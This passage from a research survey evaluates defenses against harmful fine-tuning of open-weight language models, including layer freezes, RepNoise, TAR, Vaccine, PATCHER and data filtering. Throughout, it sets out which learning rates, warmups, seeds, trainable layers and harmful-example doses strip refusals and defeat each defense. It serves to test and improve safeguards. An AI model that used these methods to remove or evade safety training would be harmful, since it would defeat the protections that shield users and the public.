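SPPFT, the layer freeze from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, blocks gradients during full fine-tuning, whereas this setup restricts adapters. SPPFT also protects a narrow band of layers in the middle of the model rather than every layer up to a given depth. Either difference might have made the freeze effective, so Lee and colleagues tested both.

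They first repeated the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with full fine-tuning. The unsafe rate below is the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard labeled unsafe. The last column compares how far the average trainable matrix moved with how far it moved in the unrestricted attack.

| Layers frozen | Refusal | Unsafe answers | Final training loss | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
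| None | 0% | 96–98% | 0.13–0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0–17 (located) | 0–1% | 67–85% | 0.14–0.16 | 1.09–1.25 |
| 14–31 (matched) | 0–1% | 96–98% | 0.39–0.42 | 1.14–1.28 |

As in the two-weight model, the weights that were still trainable changed more. The pattern was stronger when Lee and colleagues returned to LoRA and froze more layers in five stages, from the first six to the first 28. By the last stage, the total update was 0.55 times the size of the unrestricted one, but the average update to each trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large.

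The training losses are harder to explain by a simple delay. The attacker fitted the harmful examples as closely with the located layers frozen as with nothing frozen. Freezing the matched layers made the fit much worse, but the model still gave unsafe answers as often as it did after the unrestricted attack. A model can evidently lose its refusals well before it has learned its training data, so a high loss on the attacker's data does not show that a defense is working.

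Lee and colleagues then froze the exact band of layers that SPPFT's designers had published for each of four models. In this experiment, each matched freeze covers an equally wide band higher in the model.

| Model | Published band | Refusal before attack | No freeze | Published band frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
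| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

With the published band frozen, refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. The highest rate came from gemma-2b-it, the smallest model, where the band covers a third of the layers. Even there, the matched freeze did better on one of the three seeds, and on Llama-2-7b-chat it preserved more refusals overall. Llama Guard labeled between 66% and 99% of the band-frozen models' answers unsafe, so the method also does poorly when measured by harmful answers instead of refusals.

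These results fall far short of the original claim that SPPFT can "significantly preserve LLM security". Lee and colleagues point to the milder training data in the original tests, but their account of those tests may be incomplete. Gahyun Baek's lecture slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list four kinds of attack in the original tests, including a "harmful data attack", and report a much lower harmful rate than with full fine-tuning. If the slides are right, the kind of data can't fully explain the difference. The amount may matter more, since a freeze can withstand five harmful examples but fail against 100.

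### Fewer unsafe answers

The freeze had one clear benefit at 100 examples. In the main LoRA experiment, models with their located layers frozen stopped refusing, but they gave fewer unsafe answers than models attacked without a freeze.

| Model | No freeze | Located freeze | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
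| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The reduction was small on Llama-3.1-8B and large on OLMo-2-13B. To check that the frozen models hadn't simply stopped working, Lee and colleagues pooled 1,800 answers per attack from the six models and counted those that contained no recognizable refusal phrase but that Llama Guard labeled safe. There were 131 (7%) after the unrestricted attack and 535 (30%) after the attack on the frozen models. Only one of the 535 failed their checks for degenerate text, and 360 contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama-3.1-8B repeated the request and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical".

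The matched freeze produced little of this effect, so the protection can't come only from reducing the number of layers the attacker could train. The comparison is cleanest on Tulu-3-8B-DPO, where the two freezes divide the model exactly in half. Freezing the lower half brought the unsafe rate down to 53–74%, while freezing the upper half left it at 89–92%. On the other models the two frozen blocks overlap, because each covers more than half of the layers. On Yi-1.5-9B, each block has 40 layers and 32 of them are in both, so the freezes differ only in whether the attacker can train the first eight layers or the last eight.

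In the full fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B, the located freeze reduced unsafe answers without making the model worse at fitting the harmful training examples. This may be because the upper layers can learn to reproduce harmful answers but generalize less well to new requests, though Lee and colleagues didn't test that directly. The same freeze helped more under full fine-tuning (67–85% unsafe) than under LoRA (89–92%), but the two runs also used different optimizers and learning rates.

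Wei and colleagues' measure counts a warning like the one from Llama-3.1-8B as a successful attack, so freezing two thirds of the weights in their older experiment could have produced a similar reduction in harm despite the 89% success rate. But a reduction of this size is too small for a provider to rely on. In the best case, OLMo-2-13B, between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the answers to harmful prompts were still unsafe.

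### One, two or four trainable layers

If freezing half or more of the model doesn't preserve refusals, a designer could freeze nearly all of it. Lee and colleagues let the attacker train only the last two layers, and then only the last one, again with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Refusal, last two trainable | Refusal, last one trainable | Unsafe, last two trainable | Unsafe, last one trainable |
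|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 63–71% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 1–4% | 0–4% | 8–20% | 51–61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 39–64% | 29–59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 10–17% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0–1% | 0% |

On four of the six models, training a single layer was enough to remove almost all explicit refusals. This may be because the last layer directly affects the choice of each token, and a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. A small change to that layer can stop the model from opening with an apology, regardless of what the earlier layers computed about the request.

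Models that stopped apologizing didn't always become harmful, though. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused after these attacks, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. Training more layers also didn't reliably increase harm. Tulu-3-8B-DPO gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts when the attacker trained one layer, but to at most a fifth with two.

The position of the trainable layers mattered more than their number. When the attacker trained the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B instead of the last two, refusal fell to 1–3% and 73–86% of the answers were unsafe. Training the first four layers succeeded by both measures on all six models, with refusal at 0–32% and unsafe answers at 50–95%. Training the last four was less effective. It removed most refusals on five models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of the prompts. On Tulu-3-8B-DPO, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, no more than 28% of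 the answers were unsafe.

This is a serious problem for any anchor that freezes a band of middle layers. All four published SPPFT bands leave at least the first six layers trainable, and training only the first four was enough for the attack to work in every model Lee and colleagues attacked this way. Those experiments used LoRA and different models from the ones with published bands, so they don't test SPPFT itself. But they suggest that designers who freeze layers should start with the first layer, even if localization identifies the middle ones.

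The two OLMo models are the exceptions to the general failure. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B kept nearly all its refusals and gave no unsafe answers on any seed, and Lee and colleagues accept the narrowest freezes on these two models as a working defense. Such a freeze would probably make fine-tuning much less useful to a customer, since training one layer in 40 leaves little room to learn a new task, but the tests of task learning covered only the 18-layer freeze on Llama-3.1-8B.

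The OLMo result also might not last if training continued. The restricted attacks all used the standard three passes through the data and supervised training on examples from a single harmful dataset. In the two-weight model, a freeze that still looked useful at step 22 had almost no effect left by step 45. The last layer of OLMo-2-13B may be unable to undo the model's refusals, or it may only need more steps or a higher learning rate.

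## Changing the learning rate, optimizer and number of steps

After choosing which weights to train, an attacker also chooses a learning rate, an optimizer, a number of steps, and minor settings such as the order of the examples. Designers have usually tested their defenses against one combination of these settings or a few similar ones, and several defenses that looked durable failed when someone else changed the settings.

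Most of this evidence concerns defenses that alter the whole model before release, so it doesn't test localized anchors directly. It is useful mainly as a warning about test methods, and less so for predicting how a particular freeze will fail.

A simple bound shows why the settings have to be considered together. Suppose an attacker runs plain gradient descent for $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, and the gradient is never longer than $G$. The weights can then move no further than

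$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \le \eta\,T\,G$$

If a defense keeps the model safe within a distance $\rho$ of the released weights, the attacker needs at least $\rho/(\eta G)$ steps to leave that region. Tripling the learning rate cuts that minimum to a third, so a delay measured in steps means little unless the learning rate is known. In the two-weight model, for example, an attacker could cancel the whole delay from the freeze by doubling the learning rate. Training becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high, which limits how far an attacker can shorten the delay this way.

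### Small changes that broke RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defenses whose designers had made unusually specific claims. One of them, RepNoise, trains a model until its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

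The other defense, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. It scrambles the model's activations on text about topics such as biological weapons, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It succeeds if accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, stays near the 25% expected from guessing. TAR's designers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it resists up to 5,000 training steps.

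RepNoise's original test always used the harmful examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and learning rates, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the original report was accurate. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. An attacker can easily run the training five times and keep the best result.

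TAR failed in the same way. Its designers had reported that two of the three attacks chosen for the retest failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The training software also affected the results. Each defense came with its own custom training program, which Qi and colleagues replaced with the widely used Hugging Face trainer while keeping the listed settings. The attack on RepNoise then worked about as well as it did on the undefended model, and more consistently than before. The two programs differed in details such as which tokens count towards the loss. A list of hyperparameters therefore doesn't fully specify an attack, and two research groups using the same list can disagree about whether a defense works.

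The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule. Many recipes begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. One of the published attacks on TAR used 30 warmup steps and then a constant rate, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and let the rate decay afterwards, and the new attack succeeded consistently.

The researchers found this fix by examining how TAR worked. In the failed attacks, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect the oversized updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. A longer warmup kept the early updates small, and the loss then fell smoothly. TAR's protection may therefore have come largely from making the start of training unstable, much as some image defenses had worked by spoiling the gradient. This attack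 needed a lower learning rate at the start, so an evaluator who tried only higher ones would have missed it.

Another experiment suggests that TAR never removed the knowledge from the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the biology text that its designers had wanted it to retain. That text should not have taught the model anything TAR was meant to remove, but accuracy on the weapons questions largely recovered.

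Some of the weakness was already visible in TAR's original results, where an attack using LoRA largely broke the defense, although full fine-tuning with the same hyperparameters did not. The main table hid this failure because it gave the mean over all 28 attacks. For biological weapons, 20 of the 28 were variations of one fine-tuning method on one dataset. Such a mean depends on how many weak attacks the evaluator includes.

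Qi and colleagues retested only two defenses, but the retests were fair. They used only fine-tuning, as the designers of both defenses had, and mostly stayed within the conditions the designers claimed to cover. They suggest making future claims as narrow as the ratings on safes. For example, a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Training for longer

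Zloczower and colleagues kept the rest of the recipe fixed and continued training. Their review of fifteen defenses gave them reason to expect that this would be enough, because each defense relied on a limited model of the attacker and the training objectives reduced to four templates. In the table, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss that keeps the released model safe and useful, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers (high when the model has not learned them), and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on general tasks.

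| What the defender minimizes | What this protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The highest $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ that any small change to the model can cause, plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c$ | Safety under bounded changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta\mathcal{L}_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}$ | The removal of harmful information from current activations | RepNoise |
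| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda R(\theta')$ | A desired property of $\theta'$, the model after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ | A link between learning harm and losing ability | SDD, SEAM |

The terms $R_{\text{purge}}$, $R$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ stand for whatever penalty a particular method uses, and the Greek letters in front set their strength.

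Each objective covers a limited range of attacks. Vaccine, for example, trains the model to keep refusing when its activations shift by a limited amount, but an attacker can shift them further. A defense trained against a short simulated attack hasn't been trained directly against a longer one. The protection could still extend beyond the range covered in training, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

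Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models. They then trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps with a batch size of eight). They ran each attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

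A judge model scored how useful each answer was for the harmful request, from 0 to 1. In all 72 defended runs, the average score was higher at the end than at release. The rise was 0.372 on average and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

The "72 out of 72" figure counts any rise, however small, so comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, and the undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference. They often didn't delay the rise much either. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model.

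Results varied more on the other models. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness during the attack | Capability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
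| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was more harmful and more capable than the released one. On Qwen3, VAA did limit the attacker, but largely because the attack badly damaged the model's capabilities. The model's final accuracy was 0.255, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

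VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, and it held at all three learning rates. However, the defended Zephyr was much less accurate even before any attack, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. VAA did not keep harmfulness low on Qwen3, so the success may depend on something particular to Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack lasted only three epochs, and that VAA might fail under a longer one.

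Each run used a single random seed. Given how shuffling affected RepNoise, this probably makes the attacks look weaker than they are, since an attacker could try several seeds and keep the most damaging result. The curves also don't reliably show how few steps a successful attack needs, because warmup took up the first 337 steps and someone planning a brief attack would have used a shorter warmup.

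### Learning rates and optimizers one at a time

The best controlled comparisons of learning rates and optimizers come from image models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, studied "immunization", which means altering a model before release so that later training towards some unwanted ability fails. In their main tests, the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to imitate an artist whose style the defender has tried to block. They measure the remaining protection as

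$$\mathrm{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{immunized}}}{U_{\text{original}}}$$

where $U$ is how closely the fine-tuned model reproduces the style. A value of 0 means that immunization made no difference, and a negative value means that the immunized model learned the style better than the original did.

The designers of two methods, IMMA and CLAMP, had tested them against an attacker using a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Li and colleagues raised it and left everything else alone. These are averages over their five artists:

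| Learning rates | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker at $10^{-4}$ | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Attacker at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Attacker at $10^{-3}$ | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Attacker and defender both at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6.0 | 14.7 |

Protection fell because the immunized models reproduced the styles much better at the higher learning rates, while the original model reproduced them about as well as before. For a third method, MIMA, which blocks several artists at once, average protection dropped from 20.8 to –5.3 when the attacker used a rate of $10^{-3}$.

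The last row of the table shows the result when the defender prepares for the higher learning rate. Li and colleagues repeated the immunization against a simulated attacker who used $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and protection was no better than before. Knowing the attacker's learning rate was evidently not enough, but they tried only one matched rate, and a defense trained against a wide range of rates might do better.

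An attacker can get a similar effect without changing the nominal learning rate. Li and colleagues rescaled the weights in the model's attention layers so that its outputs stayed exactly the same, but a given LoRA update had ten times the effect through some matrices and a tenth through others. Average protection fell to 8.1 for IMMA and 9.6 for CLAMP, so a defense that depends on how the weights are scaled can fail even when rescaling them leaves the model's initial outputs unchanged. Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 also weakened both methods for the two artists they tested, though less sharply.

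The choice of optimizer matters most when the defense works by slowing optimization. CondNum, a method for image classifiers, makes the harmful task badly conditioned, meaning the loss curves steeply in some directions and barely in others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02, and at a rate of 0.01 it removes only 1% of the error per step in the flatter direction. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, so it can move faster in flat directions, at least when those directions line up with individual parameters.

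Li and colleagues replaced plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, and protection fell from 5.6 to 0.9 on a flower-recognition task and from 35.6 to 10.1 on a vehicle-recognition task. They had already used the best learning rate for SGD on each dataset, so poor tuning alone doesn't explain the difference.

Adam isn't always the stronger optimizer for an attack. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained language models with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. Fine-tuning attacks on these models progressed more slowly with AdamW, a common version of Adam, than with Muon, so an evaluator who used only AdamW would have overstated the models' resistance. The best number of warmup steps also varied. These attacks were fastest with three steps under AdamW and none under Muon, whereas the reliable attack on TAR used 100. A single standard recipe is therefore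 unlikely to be strong against every defense.

Li and colleagues tested CLAMP on three small language models, but in those tests they changed only the attacker's data, so their study of immunization doesn't establish how much the learning rate matters for refusal.

### How far this applies to a freeze

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures of all these defenses partly to the lack of enforcement after release. A localized freeze differs because, in provider-run fine-tuning, the provider enforces it at every step, so the frozen weights don't change at any learning rate. A more aggressive recipe can change only the free weights, but it may find an alternative pathway through them, or find one sooner than a milder recipe would.

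This matters most for the nearly complete freezes on the OLMo models, which have held so far. RepNoise and TAR also held up in their original tests but failed later. That is a good reason not to call the OLMo freezes durable yet, though it doesn't show that they would fail.

The provider also chooses most of the training settings. Customers who can set only the number of epochs, as on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, can't switch optimizers or lengthen the warmup, but they can train for longer. They can also pay to run the same job several times and keep the most harmful result, which is roughly how the shuffled attacks beat RepNoise. A provider who tests a freeze with one seed and the default number of epochs therefore hasn't covered two things customers can easily vary.

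For open weights, the closest thing to a direct test involves T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that uses localization to decide where to harden the model. It selects layers by the size of their gradients on harmful data, then trains the model to keep refusing when the activations in those layers shift. Those layers can still change during later fine-tuning.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied T-Vaccine to two Llama-3 models with its designers' default settings and searched over 40 training configurations for each attack. T-Vaccine severely damaged the models' general knowledge, cutting scores on the MMLU-Pro test from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10. Average harmfulness after the malicious attacks was still at least 0.70 on the 0-to-1 scale. Choosing particular layers evidently did not make this defense durable, but the result doesn't show what would have happened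 if those layers had been kept frozen.

### Training against longer attacks

If defenses fail because they were trained against short attacks, a designer can try training against longer ones. But TAR simulates a fresh attack for every update to the defended model, which takes a great deal of compute when each attack has hundreds of steps.

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses its attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the real model for 1,000 steps on the loss

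$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term asks the model to stay safe even after someone adds the recorded attack to its weights. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times with a new attack each time. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the main tests, this took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the two stages ran in parallel.

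The test attack updated every weight for 2,000 steps. This table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench afterwards:

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The gains are large on the first two datasets, against an attack more than six times as long as the simulated ones. PATCHER's simulated attacks used separate BeaverTails examples, and the benefit nearly vanished on Toxic-DPO, so the benefit depends heavily on whether the attacker's data resembles the defender's.

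Lengthening the simulated attacks also has diminishing returns. Protection improved quickly as the simulation grew from 50 steps to 300, then leveled off. The paper's own analysis gives a reason to expect limits. It considers how far the gradient that PATCHER follows may be from the one that would best reduce unsafe behavior after the real attack. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error is at most about

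$$a\,\eta N + b\,\eta\,(N - n)$$

where $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the shape of the losses on safe and harmful answers. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does. Since this is only an upper bound, a larger value doesn't mean that the defense will fail, but the theory promises less and less as the attacker trains for longer.

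The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. In the main experiment, both used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The PATCHER paper reports that the defense also withstands attacks with other numbers of steps. But the results on IMMA and CLAMP show how much a matched learning rate can exaggerate a defense's strength, although those methods protect a different kind of model.

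The step count makes the test look tougher than it was. Each of the 2,000 steps used four examples, and only a fifth of the data was harmful, so the model processed about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats. In the 3,375-step attack on Vaccine and the other five defenses, the model processed 27,000, about 17 times as many in only 1.7 times as many steps. The two experiments used different models and trained different sets of weights, so these counts don't translate directly into attack strength.

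Hossain and colleagues examined the gap between weak and strong attacks more directly. They tuned the settings of two defenses to resist a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses.

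So a defense can pass its designers' test and still offer almost no protection against a determined attacker. Because the strong attack used both more steps and a larger share of harmful data, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Other defenses show a similar gap. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams ran the attacks, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps.

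### Filtering the training data and measuring the extra cost

A more radical defense is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) did this by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, which a language model learns from first. According to Glarou and Jaggi, that work shows that filtering can remain effective under extensive adversarial fine-tuning.

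Glarou and Jaggi asked whether a developer could do better by also using the removed text. They pretrained models of up to about one billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. For every 50 ordinary training steps, their method, DETER, adds one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

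They then measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed an attacker needed before the model could predict such papers as well as a model pretrained without any filtering. The last column shows this count divided by the count for the filtered model. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that got the attacker to that point fastest. A single recipe that suited one model better than another would have distorted the ratio.

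| Method, largest model | Extra loss on medical questions before the attack | Tokens needed | Ratio to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

After pretraining, RMU scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject, somewhat like the first stage of TAR. It appeared to have removed the most medical knowledge of the four methods before the attack, but proved barely more durable than plain filtering. Low performance on the unwanted subject at release therefore doesn't reliably predict how long the protection will last.

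The ratio of 20 depends on a very small baseline. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, and the filtered model needed two or three steps to reach the target, while the DETER model needed about 51. Even 51 steps used only 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining, and every method reached the target within the attack budget. The ratio grew with model size, from about 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at one billion. If that trend continued, attacking large models could take a serious amount of compute, but nobody has shown that the trend continues.

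The attacks' target, matching the unfiltered model on PubMed text, may make them look more successful than they were. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their 521-million-parameter models on medical questions at the point where they reached that target. The extra loss on those questions was still 2.32 for DETER, down from 5.33 before the attack, and 1.54 for plain filtering, up from 1.37. The attacker had taught these models to predict the wording of medical papers without restoring much of their ability to answer medical questions. This may help explain why filtering can resist attack in one study and appear to fail after 0.1 million tokens in another.

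Filtering and refusal anchors deal with different parts of the problem. If an attacker trains away the refusals of a filtered model, the model will comply but lack some of the knowledge the attacker wanted. Filtering is useful for a subject such as biological weapons, where a developer can identify the relevant text. It does much less for requests that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter. For those requests, the model's safety still depends on whether the refusals survive.

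## Changing the amount and mix of training data

Customers of a fine-tuning service always supply the data, even if they can't change the optimizer or unfreeze a layer. They decide how many harmful examples to include and how much ordinary data to mix in, and both choices affect how well an anchor appears to work.

### Dose, fraction and total training

The dose is the number of harmful examples in the training data, and the harmful fraction is their share of it. Neither is the same as the total amount of training. If a dataset has $N$ examples, a fraction $f$ of them harmful, and the trainer makes $E$ passes through it in batches of $B$, then

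$$\text{dose} = fN, \qquad \text{steps} = \frac{EN}{B}$$

A dataset of 100 examples that is 5% harmful contains five harmful examples. The table compares this dataset with two others, using Lee and colleagues' default settings of three passes and batches of four.

| Dataset | Harmful fraction | Dose | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples alone | 100% | 5 | 6 |
| 5 harmful and 95 ordinary | 5% | 5 | 75 |
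| 500 harmful and 9,500 ordinary | 5% | 500 | 7,500 |

"5% harmful" can therefore describe a very small attack or a large one. Many tests also change the dose and the fraction together. *GradShield* (2026), which proposes a way to filter training data, keeps the dataset at 1,000 examples and raises the harmful fraction from 10% to 90%. This also raises the dose from 100 to 900 harmful examples, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. Its mildest test already uses 100 harmful examples, the dose at which freezing the located layers failed to preserve refusals on all six models.

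### A few harmful examples

Lee and colleagues also tested that freeze at lower doses, again with three random seeds. They counted an attack as successful only if it left the undefended model refusing at most 20% of harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Dose | Before attack | No freeze | Located freeze | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
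| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5, 10 | n/a | No successful attack | n/a | n/a |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the located freeze kept almost all refusals and the matched freeze kept less than a quarter. Both freezes cover the same number of layers, so most of the protection must have come from the position of the frozen layers. OLMo-2-7B shows a similar pattern. On Tulu, the located freeze kept only some of the refusals, but the matched freeze kept almost none. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because the ranges for the two freezes overlap.

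The Yi result doesn't show whether the position of the frozen layers matters, because the matched freeze blocked the attack almost as well. The protection could come from the 32 layers that both freezes cover, or from leaving the attacker only eight layers to train.

Five or ten examples did not break even the undefended OLMo-2-13B, so these runs could not show whether the freeze helps. In a separate series of runs, ten examples broke the same model on all three seeds. Results may vary between sets of runs when the number of examples is close to the minimum needed to break the model.

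The smallest number of examples needed for a successful attack also differs between models. In the separate series, five examples were enough for Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but attacks on Tulu and OLMo-2-7B succeeded only with 25 or more. If a frozen Tulu withstands ten examples, that is little evidence that the freeze works, because the undefended model withstands them too.

The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held against ten examples but failed at 25. Five are enough without the freeze, so it at least doubles the number an attacker needs. However, the attacker only has to find about 20 more examples.

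The number of attack examples can also affect which layers a designer freezes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average transition depth was layer 12 after an attack with five examples and layer 17 after one with 100. On all six models, it was deeper with 100 examples than with the smallest number that worked. A designer who measured only an attack with few examples would probably freeze too few layers.

### Harmful examples in an ordinary dataset

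A provider can discard a model trained only on harmful data. The harder case is a dataset that has a legitimate purpose but includes some harmful examples. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. Task loss is the average loss on reference answers held out from the ordinary data, and lower is better. It was 1.94 before fine-tuning.

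| Harmful fraction | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, located freeze | Refusal, matched freeze | Task loss, no freeze | Task loss, located freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 1.44–1.53 | 1.52–1.56 |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 1.46–1.49 | 1.54 |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 1.44–1.45 | 1.53–1.55 |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals, and 8–16% of the answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 78–94% without it. At 15%, few refusals remained, and 42–66% of the answers were unsafe.

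The frozen model learned the ordinary task at all three fractions and got most of the improvement that unrestricted training gave. The matched freeze, which leaves the lower layers trainable, did better, with a task loss of about 1.35. Those lower layers evidently suited the task, so when they are protected, the customer's model learns it somewhat less well.

The task results for the freeze were measured only by loss, which may also overstate how useful the frozen model is. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models by deleting part of the weight change. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in loss but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's written answers overlap with reference answers.

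### Whether dose or fraction matters more

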